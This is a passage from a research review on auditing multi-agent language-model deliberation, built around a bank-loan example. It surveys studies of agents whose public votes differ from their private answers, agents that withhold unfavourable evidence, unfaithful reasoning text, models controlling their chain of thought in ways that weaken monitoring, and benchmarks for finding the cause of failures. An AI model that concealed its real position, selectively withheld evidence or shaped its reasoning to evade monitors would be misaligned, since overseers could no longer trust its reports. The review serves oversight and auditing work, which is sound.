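Huang and colleagues found agents that privately adopted a claim but rarely endorsed it in public, while Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found agents that publicly supported decisions they privately opposed. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. In the promotion case, an agent's role gives it a reason for one answer, and its relationship gives it a reason to voice another. The relationship adds no information about the candidate, so the agent has little reason to change its private answer. YS's prompts go further by setting the private objection from the start.

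When the question is about someone's birthplace, by contrast, nothing in the prompt commits an agent to "Amsterdam", and repeated, confident statements from others look like evidence. Agreeing also brings no social benefit, so an agent that adopts the false answer can keep discussing the subject without stating that answer. Huang and colleagues compare their result to findings that human minorities influence private judgement more than public behaviour. The attackers were also a minority, at most three in ten, but the comparison doesn't explain how the effect arises in a language model.

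Social pressure and informational influence can both affect the same model. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tested six models and found that five conformed more when the prompt included an evaluation, which suggests social pressure. The same five also conformed in a test of informational influence, where others' answers serve as evidence about what is true.

The results also depend on how researchers classify vague messages. YS counts it as conformity when an agent privately objects to a policy but makes a neutral remark about it. Huang and colleagues count it as hidden adoption when an agent privately accepts a false claim but hedges on it in public. In both cases the agent avoids taking a clear position in public, and a transcript gives little indication of its private answer.

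### Whether a private answer deserves more trust

A private answer is still an output, and the words "off the record" might lead an agent to answer differently, because the novels and news reports in a model's training data often contain confidential remarks that contradict public ones. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the private answer as a belief and claim only that the output depends on its audience. Their controls support this claim. When the added relationship favoured the position that suited the agent's role, the same confidential wording produced private decisions that differed from the public ones in only 0.5 per cent of turns. The wording alone therefore doesn't cause the mismatch, but it might when combined with a story about a sponsor.

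Huang and colleagues' private question told agents to use their knowledge and "what was discussed", so an agent might have summarised the conversation instead of giving its own answer. To check this, they returned to the same points in the discussions and asked agents what they themselves believed to be correct. Of the answers that had been false, 86.4 per cent stayed false and 9.1 per cent became true. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no difference, so agents weren't just staying consistent with what they had said. The new wording did matter for some models. It lowered Gemma's final share of false answers from 69.8 to 54.8 per cent but left Mistral's almost unchanged.

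The format of the question can affect which kind of mismatch a study finds. Mansuri and colleagues compared asking for the public and private answers in separate calls with asking for both in a single reply. In the single reply, the private answer more often still opposed the majority, which counts as dissent that the agent kept to itself. In a separate call, the private answer had more often moved to the majority, which counts as acceptance. They therefore define "belief" as whatever their private question measures, without claiming that the model actually believes it.

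Mismatches can also arise by chance. When Hao and colleagues asked the same difficult science questions in three identical, isolated calls, 22.4 per cent of the pairs of answers disagreed. A single mismatch in the bank's log could likewise be chance variation. The average rates in the larger studies are more reliable, because their control groups went through the same procedure and showed few mismatches or false answers.

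There is no good reason to treat the private answer as the sincere one. If the two answers still differ when someone repeats and rewords the question, the public answer depended on the setting, which is a reason to give it less weight as an independent vote. Matching answers are less informative because the same pressure may have shaped both. Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's activations, but this requires access the bank may not have.

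### What private answers add to a log

Suppose the bank privately asks agent C for its decision in each round, using the same input as for its public message. The public record is "reject", "reject", "approve". Three possible private records would lead an auditor to different conclusions:

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | What the auditor can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Reject | Reject | The unanimous vote conceals an objection, and the bank should treat the decision as contested |
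| Reject | Approve | Approve | Agent C's answer changed before it could read agent A's remark about the change of bank, so the remark didn't cause the first change |
| Reject | Reject | Approve | The private answer changed together with the public one, after agent C had received the remark |

The transcript is identical in all three cases, so private answers help check whether the votes are as united as they look and estimate more accurately when an answer changed. The bank should ask for them more than once per round, to rule out chance.

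Asking the private question even once per round would add nine calls to the nine that produced the public messages. Requesting the public message and the private answer in one reply would avoid the extra calls, but Mansuri and colleagues found that this can change the result. The log should therefore record the exact wording of the private question and whether it was asked in a separate call. The prompt should also state accurately who will read the answer. Mansuri and colleagues told agents that nobody else on the panel would see it, which would still be true if an auditor read it.

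An auditor may not need to plan all this in advance. Huang and colleagues put their reworded questions to the agents after the discussions had ended, by rebuilding the original inputs from saved logs. A check of 8,840 rebuilt inputs found that all of them matched the originals exactly. The bank could do the same with a full trace if the same version of the model were still available.

For the bank to stop a bad decision, someone would have to compare the agents' public and private answers while they were still talking. In the attacks that Huang and colleagues studied, five of six models reached half of their final share of false answers within one round, and about 80 per cent of the eventual damage had occurred by round 4.

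Private answers also can't reveal evidence that an agent withheld. In the hiring task, reasoning models tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold notes that pointed to the right candidate. An auditor can discover this only by comparing the notes in each agent's prompt with those the agent shared, which again requires the full trace.

If the bank found the third pattern in the table, it could rule out that agent C had changed only its public statement. It still couldn't tell whether agent C would have switched if agent A had voted to approve without giving a reason.

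## Experiments that change messages or read model internals

A transcript shows the order of events but not their causes, so it can't show whether agent C approved the loan because of agent A's remark about the change of bank, the two votes for approval, or neither. To find out, an investigator has to resend agent C's round 3 input with one thing changed and compare the answers. ARGORA makes a similar edit to a graph of arguments and calculates the result with ordinary arithmetic. The results of rerunning a language model are harder to interpret, because its answers vary by chance and an edit may change more than the investigator intended.

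### Tests on a single model's reasoning

Researchers first made such edits to the reasoning text of single models. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a model can write a plausible explanation for its answer without mentioning the part of the prompt that biased it. The same year, Lanham and colleagues changed parts of the reasoning text and checked whether the answer also changed, which tests what Barez and colleagues call causal relevance.

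The tests with planted answers on two models from early 2025 showed that the problem persists in models that reason at length before answering. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test of 16 newer models on school mathematics and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. The test deletes one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, deleting a sentence changed the answer less than 18 per cent of the time. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, depended more on what they wrote. The test underestimates this dependence when the reasoning is repetitive, because if two sentences make the same point, deleting either one changes nothing, even if the model relies on the point.

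*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) made harsher edits to the reasoning of an agent running on GPT-4o. A program rewrote the first step so that it contradicted the original, and the agent continued from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored how similar the new answer was to the old one. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, but its final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1.

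Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answer barely changes despite the contradiction. The violation rate was 96 per cent for science, 92 per cent for general knowledge and 20 per cent for mathematics. A difference like this is plausible, because a model can recall facts about the climate but has to work out a sum. The exact figures are less reliable. Khanzadeh describes a set-up with 500 queries, but the overall rate of 77 per cent is based on 30 reasoning traces, and rates of 92 and 96 per cent can't both come from 30 traces divided among three subjects.

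Also, not all of these cases are clearly unfaithful. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in its next steps and returned to its original view. If it wrote that correction down, a reader could follow how it reached the answer.

Researchers have not agreed on one measure of faithfulness. Some tests edit the text, while others compare it with the model's internal computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on another. Most tests have also been limited to commercial models or a single family of open ones, usually DeepSeek, according to *Lie to Me* (2026).

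OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It examines how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they control what their reasoning text contains. Better base models and some design changes increased the first ability, and reinforcement learning could increase the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability.

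### Stopping an agent before it writes

Groups are more complicated because each agent reads other agents' reasoning as well as writing its own. Batra and colleagues separated reading from writing in debates among three copies of a model. They used 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgement and safety, and three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters each.

Agents may change their answers just because someone asks again, so the study includes a control called reflection. In this control, the same agents answer the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses. Any difference between debate and reflection should come from the messages rather than the extra rounds.

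Batra and colleagues took the cases in which an agent changed its answer and returned to the point where it had read that round's input but had not yet written anything. They then forced it to pick an option immediately. The table gives the share of cases in which this early pick matched the new answer the agent later gave.

| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
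| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

So in about half to two-thirds of the changes during debate, the agent already favoured its new answer before writing any argument for it. Agents that kept their old answer also picked it immediately 97 to 99 per cent of the time in both conditions, so forcing an early choice doesn't seem to distort the result.

Two further controls used only the Qwen model. When the researchers replaced the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, the gap between debate and reflection stayed at about 47 percentage points. It shrank to 4.6 points when they inserted reasoning that the model had written for a different question. Batra and colleagues conclude that text that only looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But most of the shrinkage came from the reflection figure, which rose from 22 to 48 per cent, while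 the debate figure fell only from 65 to 53. This control is hard to interpret because unrelated reasoning seems to disrupt an agent's tendency to keep its previous answer.

If agent C behaved like these models, it may well have favoured approval before it wrote that the change of bank explained the missed payments. Its stated reason could still be faithful, because agent A's remark might have persuaded agent C while it was reading, before it wrote its own message. To test whether it did, the investigator has to edit agent A's message.

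### Which part of a message changes the answer

Suppose the bank reruns agent C's last turn with four versions of the other agents' messages, 100 times each. The results here are invented.

| What agent C receives from the others | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Votes and reasons | 80 |
| Votes only | 35 |
| Reasons only | 72 |
| Nothing | 30 |

These numbers would suggest that the reasons mattered and the votes hardly did. Many reruns are necessary because a model usually picks each word partly at random, so a single rerun would be almost uninformative. Even with 100 runs, chance alone can move such a figure by about ten points.

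Batra and colleagues used the same four versions but avoided most of the repetition by reading the probabilities directly. If X is the agent's previous answer and Y is the answer of a disagreeing agent, they calculate the margin

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

The margin is negative when the agent gives its old answer a higher probability than the other agent's answer, and positive when it gives the old answer a lower one. Suppose that without any messages, agent C gives "approve" a probability of 0.20 and "reject" 0.80. Its margin is log 0.20 − log 0.80 = −1.39. Adding 0.69 to a margin doubles the odds of switching.

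On average, the Qwen model's margin rose by 0.59 when it received only the other agents' answers, by 1.31 when it received only their reasoning, and by 1.95 when it received both. Applied to agent C, those averages would have this effect:

| Message | Margin | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.39 | 20% |
| Answers only | −0.80 | 31% |
| Reasoning only | −0.08 | 48% |
| Both | 0.56 | 64% |

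Reasoning therefore accounted for 1.31/(0.59 + 1.31), or 69 per cent, of the sum of the two separate effects. The share was 60 per cent for Gemma. On moral questions, where the study gives figures for all three models, it ranged from 66 to 70 per cent. The two effects added up to about the effect of the full message only for Qwen. The full message had more influence than its parts combined for Llama, and less for Gemma.

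This is some of the best evidence that agents respond to more than a count of votes, but it doesn't show that they respond to good arguments. The researchers removed only the line that stated the final answer, so the reasoning above it may still have made the conclusion obvious. To separate persuasion from copying, the bank would also need a version in which agent A supports approval with an irrelevant reason.

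Labels also matter. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, so that the prompt presented another agent's text as the agent's own previous opinion. In a separate test, they described the other agent as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table converts the average changes in margin into changes in odds.

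| Change to the label | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Another agent" becomes "you" | × 2.1 | × 3.0 | × 3.7 |
| Poor record becomes strong record | × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 6.7 |
| Ordinary person becomes professor | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 |

Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect, so position doesn't explain the agent's preference for its "own" text. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a source with no description at all. The agent had no way to check these descriptions, which were invented, though giving more weight to a reliable source is sensible in general. If the bank's program introduced agent A as "the senior credit analyst with an excellent record", that phrase could help to decide the loan, but an auditor would find it only in the stored prompts, not in any agent's message.

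Another experiment traced how this influence travels inside the models. A language model mostly uses information from earlier words through a mechanism called attention. Blocking all attention to the disagreeing messages removed their whole effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80 per cent of it in Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers instead carry earlier text forward in a kind of running summary, which the block didn't affect. A tool that traces only attention would therefore miss some of the influence in a model of this type.

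### What this does to agreement

Messages that change individual agents' answers also make a group's votes less independent. Batra and colleagues compared the group's final answers with a majority vote on the first answers and with the results of reflection.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of debate compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points, inconclusive | +1.2 points |
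| Unanimous wrong answers compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Two-to-one splits that became unanimous and kept the majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

Debating agents agree more often whether they are right or wrong, so some increase in unanimous errors is unsurprising. But the increase is worrying when the first majority is wrong. In those cases, the Qwen and Llama groups both ended unanimously on the same wrong answer 76 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 54 per cent for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama after reflection.

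The study expresses the loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ measures how much the agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are independent, which gives three effective voters, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together, which gives one. If ρ is 0.9, the result is 3/2.8, or about 1.07 effective voters. Three rounds of debate left this number with all three models, while reflection left 1.27 to 1.62. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate reduced the number to between 1.02 and 1.07. By this measure, the bank's unanimous vote might be little more informative than the opinion of a single agent.

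These results come from one style of debate, in English, among copies of small models. Larger models might resist weak messages better, or write more persuasive messages. Experiments on a model's internals require access to its parameters, which the companies that make the most capable models don't publish.

### Influence that the words don't carry

Editing messages can't detect influence that travels outside their text. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, tested for such influence with a 7-billion-parameter model that plays two roles in one continuous computation. The proposer reasons privately and makes a public statement. The verifier then replies, but is blocked from reading the proposer's private reasoning.

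Lorup replaced the proposer's private reasoning with a passage of the same length from another problem, kept every public word the same, and measured whether the verifier's actual reply became less likely. The swap made the reply at least about 5 per cent less likely per token (a word or part of a word) in 24 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the model version. Swapping the verifier's private reasoning had the same effect on the proposer's reply in 2 to 7 per cent of cases.

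This happens because a model computes internal numbers for each word. The numbers for the public statement depended on the private reasoning before it, and the verifier could use those numbers as well as the words. When Lorup cut this connection, the effect vanished in all 13,734 tests. This result follows largely from the test's design, but it does confirm that the effect passed through the internal numbers.

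The bank's agents probably don't have this channel, because they run in separate calls and exchange only text. Each model has to compute its own numbers from the words it receives. But when several roles share one computation, even a perfect transcript would leave out part of what passed between them.

Simpler checks for leaked private text failed. A search for shared phrases flagged leaks in 84 per cent of cases, mostly because both roles had worked out the same equations from the same problem. So if an auditor finds agent A's wording in agent C's message, agent C may not have copied it. Lorup also planted nonsense in the private text to see if the verifier would repeat it. The verifier never did, even when it could read the full text.

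### Looking for a fact that nobody mentions

An agent may change its answer and still compute something that points to the old one. *Silent Dissent*, by Ziang Ni and Peng Zou, looks for this with two-step questions. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to identify the country as Spain, a word that never appears in the discussion, and then identify the capital as Madrid.

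The agent first completes the sentence alone, and Ni and Zou keep only the questions it gets right. Scripted peers, usually three, then all assert the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent completes the sentence again. If it now says Rome, Ni and Zou check whether they can still detect "Spain" in its activations.

Their main instrument is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every word, and the numbers at the last layer determine what it writes next. The numbers in the middle don't correspond to words in any obvious way. To translate them, Anthropic's researchers calculated how a slight change at a middle layer would alter the last layer, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

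J = average of (change at the last layer / change at the middle layer)

J is a large table of numbers. Multiplying a model's middle-layer numbers by J gives an estimate of what they would contribute at the last layer, and the model's output step turns that estimate into a ranked list of words. These are roughly the words the model is disposed to say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J and reads middle layers as if they used the last layer's format.

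According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens works mainly on single tokens and only in a middle range of layers, because early readings are noisy and late ones just show the coming output. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, treats what the lens finds as something that hopefully approximates the concepts a model uses, not as the concepts themselves.

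Ni and Zou measured how often the unstated fact ranked among the top 100 tokens in the model's vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated fact. A score of 0 means the two facts ranked in the top 100 equally often. They fixed their main hypotheses and the layers to examine before collecting the test data.

| Model | Agents that gave in | Score, Jacobian lens | Score, logit lens | Gave in with earlier answer hidden | Score with earlier answer hidden |
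|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

The scores in the third and fourth columns cover only agents that gave in while they could see their own earlier answer. In three models, the original fact was often still detectable while the agent wrote the majority's answer. The highest score comes from 54 agents, because few Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in.

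An agent could have recovered "Spain" from its own earlier answer, "Madrid", which was still in its prompt. The last two columns give the results when Ni and Zou replaced that answer with a note saying that the agent had submitted one. The fact was still detectable in all four models, and also when the agent had never answered before, so the models can work it out from the question alone. Hiding the earlier answer also made Qwen3.5-4B eleven times as likely to give in, so a small change to the prompt can greatly affect how easily a group agrees.

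Detecting a fact doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and added the lens's direction for the original fact to their activations. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they added the direction for an unrelated fact. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results, so the positive findings are tentative.

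Ni and Zou also report several other attempts that failed. They first tried to read an agent's preferred answer directly, as a multiple-choice letter. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report, whatever their own answer was. The agent's own letter never came first in 1,000 cases, so the method couldn't detect a disagreement they knew existed. A similar check on the later method gave scores near zero for three of the four models, so a low score is not evidence that an agent has abandoned its view. In the first round of debates without scripted peers, counting the answers that the lens favoured was no more accurate than counting the answers that the agents gave.

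Even a high score doesn't mean that the agent privately believes its old answer. Reading a question about the Sagrada Familia may lead the model to represent Spain regardless of what it then accepts about the capital. Agents that gave in also tended to represent the fact behind the majority's answer, in this case Italy. The lens detects information that could be used to form an answer, while a belief would have to play a wider role, such as guiding what the agent says and does in other situations. The example also doesn't represent every question equally well, since in three of the models no agent gave in on a question about a capital.

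The method would be difficult to apply to the loan. Ni and Zou could look for one word because each question had a single unstated fact. They also used only facts that the model already knew, which made up between 3 and 9 per cent of the collection. Agent C's objection, by contrast, is stated in the transcript, and finding "missed" or "risk" in its activations wouldn't show that it still opposed the loan.

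### When one word redirects a committee

Another weakness of reruns is that small disturbances can grow. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) studied a committee of five agents that spends 20 rounds choosing among three designs for a national health system. The agents run on Qwen2.5-7B and always write the highest-scoring token, so there is no randomness. An undisturbed rerun reproduced the original tokens in all 1,280 checks.

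At some points, though, two tokens have nearly equal scores. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai altered the model's activations once, at either a near-tie or a clear choice, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8 per cent) at near-ties and in none of the 2,560 trials at clear choices. The direction of the alteration mattered as well as its size. Pushing the two scores closer together changed the text in 43 per cent of trials, while pushing them apart changed it in 2.5 per cent.

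The researchers then let the committee continue from 15 selected changes. The wording stayed different in all 15 cases. In four, an agent's preferences or the decision changed, and in three the committee chose a different health system. This shows that changing one token can redirect a decision, but not how often it would, because the researchers picked these cases for having text that had already changed. They altered internal numbers, not messages, and some of their disturbances were as large as the activations. They also didn't measure how often hardware or software causes anything similar.

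The result still bears on experiments that edit messages. Deleting agent A's remark about the change of bank alters everything that agent C computes afterwards, which could tip a near-tie unrelated to the remark. Without randomness, the same accident would happen in every rerun, so the bank would do better to keep the randomness, repeat each version many times, and compare the deletion with a harmless edit of the same length, such as removing a sentence about the applicant's preferred branch. If agent C approved as rarely after the harmless edit as after the deletion, the bank couldn't attribute the drop in approvals to the loss of agent A's argument.

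## Benchmarks on finding the cause of a failure in a log

Investigators need a suspected cause before they can test it with a rerun. In the loan example, they can read nine short messages and notice agent A's remark about the change of bank. In a longer log, dozens of steps may look slightly wrong. Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused the failure. Researchers can mark such answers right or wrong, which they can't do for most explanations of why an agent changed its mind.

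### The right agent at the wrong step

Suppose the bank should have rejected the loan, and the log contains these steps:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Looks up the account history but opens the file of another customer with the same name |
| 2 | B | Reports that existing debts are low |
| 3 | A | Tells the others that both missed payments date from a change of bank |
| 4 | C | Drops its objection and approves |

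Most later work uses a definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ(i,t) be the same run after someone corrects agent i's mistake at step t and adjusts the later steps to match. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts. The decision would have been right if agent A had opened the right file at step 1, or if it had noticed the error before speaking at step 3. The correct attribution is therefore agent A at step 1.

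A model that reads this log and names agent A at step 3 has the right agent but the wrong step. This answer raises the model's agent accuracy, the share of logs in which it names the right agent, but not its step accuracy. A developer who trusted the answer might change how agent A presents evidence and leave the faulty lookup alone. A model that names agent C at step 4, where the damage becomes visible, gets both the agent and the step wrong.

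### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs in which agents failed to answer real-world questions. Of these logs, 126 come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each question, and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent and one step as the cause of the failure and gave a reason. They marked the cases they were unsure about, which made up 15 to 30 per cent, and discussed them until all three agreed. They then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per log.

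Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways. In the all-at-once strategy, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step strategy, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it chooses the half of the log it thinks contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

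When the model wasn't given the correct answer to the original question, the all-at-once strategy identified the right agent in just over half of the logs, but the right step in only 14 per cent of the short logs and 4 per cent of the long ones. Step-by-step reading was better at finding the exact step, but on the short logs all three strategies did worse than choosing a step at random. Giving the model the correct answer raised the step-by-step score on short logs from 15 to 26 per cent.

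The mistakes partly cancelled out over many logs. All three strategies correctly identified which Magentic-One agent was most often at fault. That could help a developer decide what to repair, but it's little use to an applicant who wants to know what went wrong with one loan.

### The best results of 2026

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, a method that organises the log before looking for the mistake. A language model divides the run into subtasks, maps which steps used the results of which others, and writes down what each subtask required to succeed. CHIEF then works backwards from the subtasks that did not meet these requirements to the agents involved and their individual steps. If a suspicious step only repeated bad information it had received, CHIEF blames the earlier source of that information. It also discounts mistakes that later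 steps corrected.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that starts at the step where the failure becomes visible. It traces back through the information behind that step, then reads forwards to label where an error entered, spread or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. These searches produce at most four candidate causes, and a model judges which repair would have made the run succeed.

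A third approach is to use a better model. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes results from simply prompting several recent commercial models. The table compares these with random guessing and the approaches above. The figures for GPT-4o, CHIEF and EMFA are all from tests without access to the correct answer.

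| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, all-at-once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| CHIEF | 69% | 46% | 72% | 29% |
| EMFA | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompting | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompting | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
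| Claude Opus 5, prompting | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

EMFA runs on GPT-4o, so its structured search clearly helps an older model, but newer models do about as well with a plain prompt. The small differences between the last five rows mean little, because the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report all fit a test on 63 short and 28 long logs, in which each long log accounts for 3.6 points. Even the best of these results misses the exact step in nearly half of the short logs and about three-fifths of the long ones.

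The step accuracy of all three original strategies fell to nearly zero on long Magentic-One logs (93 to 130 steps). Liao and colleagues report that EMFA performs relatively well across six ranges of length, although it identifies the right agent less often in some of the longer ones. Each range contains only 9 to 11 logs, so one lucky answer can noticeably change the accuracy for that range.

An investigator may only need to know roughly where the mistake is. On the long logs, GPT-4o's all-at-once answer was within five steps of the labelled step 43 per cent of the time. That would narrow the search, but the investigator would have to read up to 11 steps and would still miss the mistake more often than not.

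### Whether fuller traces help

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21 per cent of Who&When's failures from such logs. The paper's own benchmark contains 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and the benchmark counts its planning and tool-use modules as separate components. A program between the agents and the language model recorded every request and reply.

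This directly tests whether recording more helps, because the failures and their labels stay the same while the reader gets less of the record. The table gives results for an agent that can search the trace and look up fields as needed.

| What the reader receives | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or system description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
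| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter most for finding the step that caused the failure. In the loan example, a log of outputs would contain agent A's claim about the change of bank, but not the account history, which had another customer's details on it. The reader might conclude that agent A had invented the claim. With the inputs, the reader could see that agent A had accurately described the wrong file.

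More material also makes the log harder to read. In this benchmark, reading the whole log at once worked better than reading it step by step, whereas on Who&When reading step by step was better for finding the faulty step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that the later prompts had accumulated more text than the model could use effectively. Early mistakes in Magentic-One were also hard to find, even with full traces. Step accuracy was 8 per cent for the third of failures that began earliest and 52 per cent for the third that began latest. An early planning error may look harmless until much later, when several other things have also gone wrong.

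The evidence supports keeping inputs, but it does not suggest that a complete record is enough to find the cause of a failure. Even with the full trace and the correct answer, the reader named the wrong step about 70 per cent of the time.

### Whether a failure has one cause

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also assigns blame differently from Who&When. If one agent makes a mistake that another was supposed to catch, the failure belongs to the agent that missed it. Suppose agent C's instructions told it to check the name on every document. The failure would still belong to agent A at step 1 under Who&When's rule, but to agent C at step 4 under the newer one. Both rules are reasonable, but a model that follows one would score zero on this failure under the other.

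*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct attribution. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16 per cent were marked by all three, 28 per cent by two, and 56 per cent by only one. In one example, agents could have tackled a question either by searching the web or by writing code, and which step looks like the mistake depends on which approach the reader expected.

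Instead of settling these disagreements, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them. They ask a model for its own list three times, combine the lists in the same way, and compare the rankings with a measure called nDCG. In its simpler version, a step that the model puts in position k earns

share of experts who marked it / log₂(k + 1)

The score is the model's total divided by the highest possible total. Suppose three experts marked step 1, two marked step 3 and one marked step 2, and the model ranks step 3 first, step 1 second and step 2 third. Its total is 0.67 + 0.63 + 0.17 = 1.46. The highest possible total is 1.59, so the model scores 0.92. A benchmark that accepted only step 1 as correct would have given the model no credit for its first choice.

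Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings scored 0.58 on long logs and 0.80 on short ones when counting the first five positions, while random rankings scored 0.24 and 0.42. In and colleagues conclude that earlier low scores came from assuming a single cause rather than from the models' limited ability.

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. The new measure gives partial credit, so higher scores are expected. Newer models have also improved greatly on Who&When, though its single-answer labels haven't changed, which suggests that the earlier models' lack of ability was a large part of the problem. And experts can disagree because one of them missed something, as well as because they have different views of how the task should have gone. But their disagreement is a good reason for an auditor to ask for several suspected causes, with reasons. Combining models from different companies helped with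 this. On long logs, one combination scored 0.50 on a stricter version of the measure, compared with 0.44 for the best single model.

### Planted errors and shortcuts

Developers can also avoid disputes about the cause of a failure by introducing the error themselves. Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, contains 12,326 failures. Its developers inject one error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails (*ReCast*, 2026). However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these logs have more than one acceptable answer.

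Planted errors can also leave traces that make them easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 logs of ALFAgent, which plays text-based games. In all but one, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the planted error, so a program could find the error almost every time by picking the last step with any reasoning. GPT-4.1, which had no training on these logs, found the error 59 per cent of the time.

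Xu and Gao also trained two small language models on the labels. The models scored nearly 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The models had mostly learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, so their original scores overstated their ability to find the cause of a failure.

Accuracy on planted errors may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program that compares the words and character sequences in each step. It found the right step in 90.9 per cent of Who&When Pro's text logs, but in 27.1 per cent of the natural failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Part of this gap comes from length, since the program chooses from about 27 steps in the natural logs and about six in the others.

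### What models compute but don't answer

Zheng and colleagues investigated whether models fail at attribution because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it. They recorded the activations of seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at the end of every step in a log. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, to pick out the mistaken step.

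With the largest model, Qwen 7B, the best prompt found the right step in 14 per cent of short logs, while the probe found it in 48 per cent. On long logs, the figures were 7 and 29 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

Grafting is another method intended to close this gap. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, tend to focus on the mistaken step, and others help to write the answer. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and pushes the second towards the winning step. This raised Qwen 7B's score on short logs from 14 to 30 per cent.

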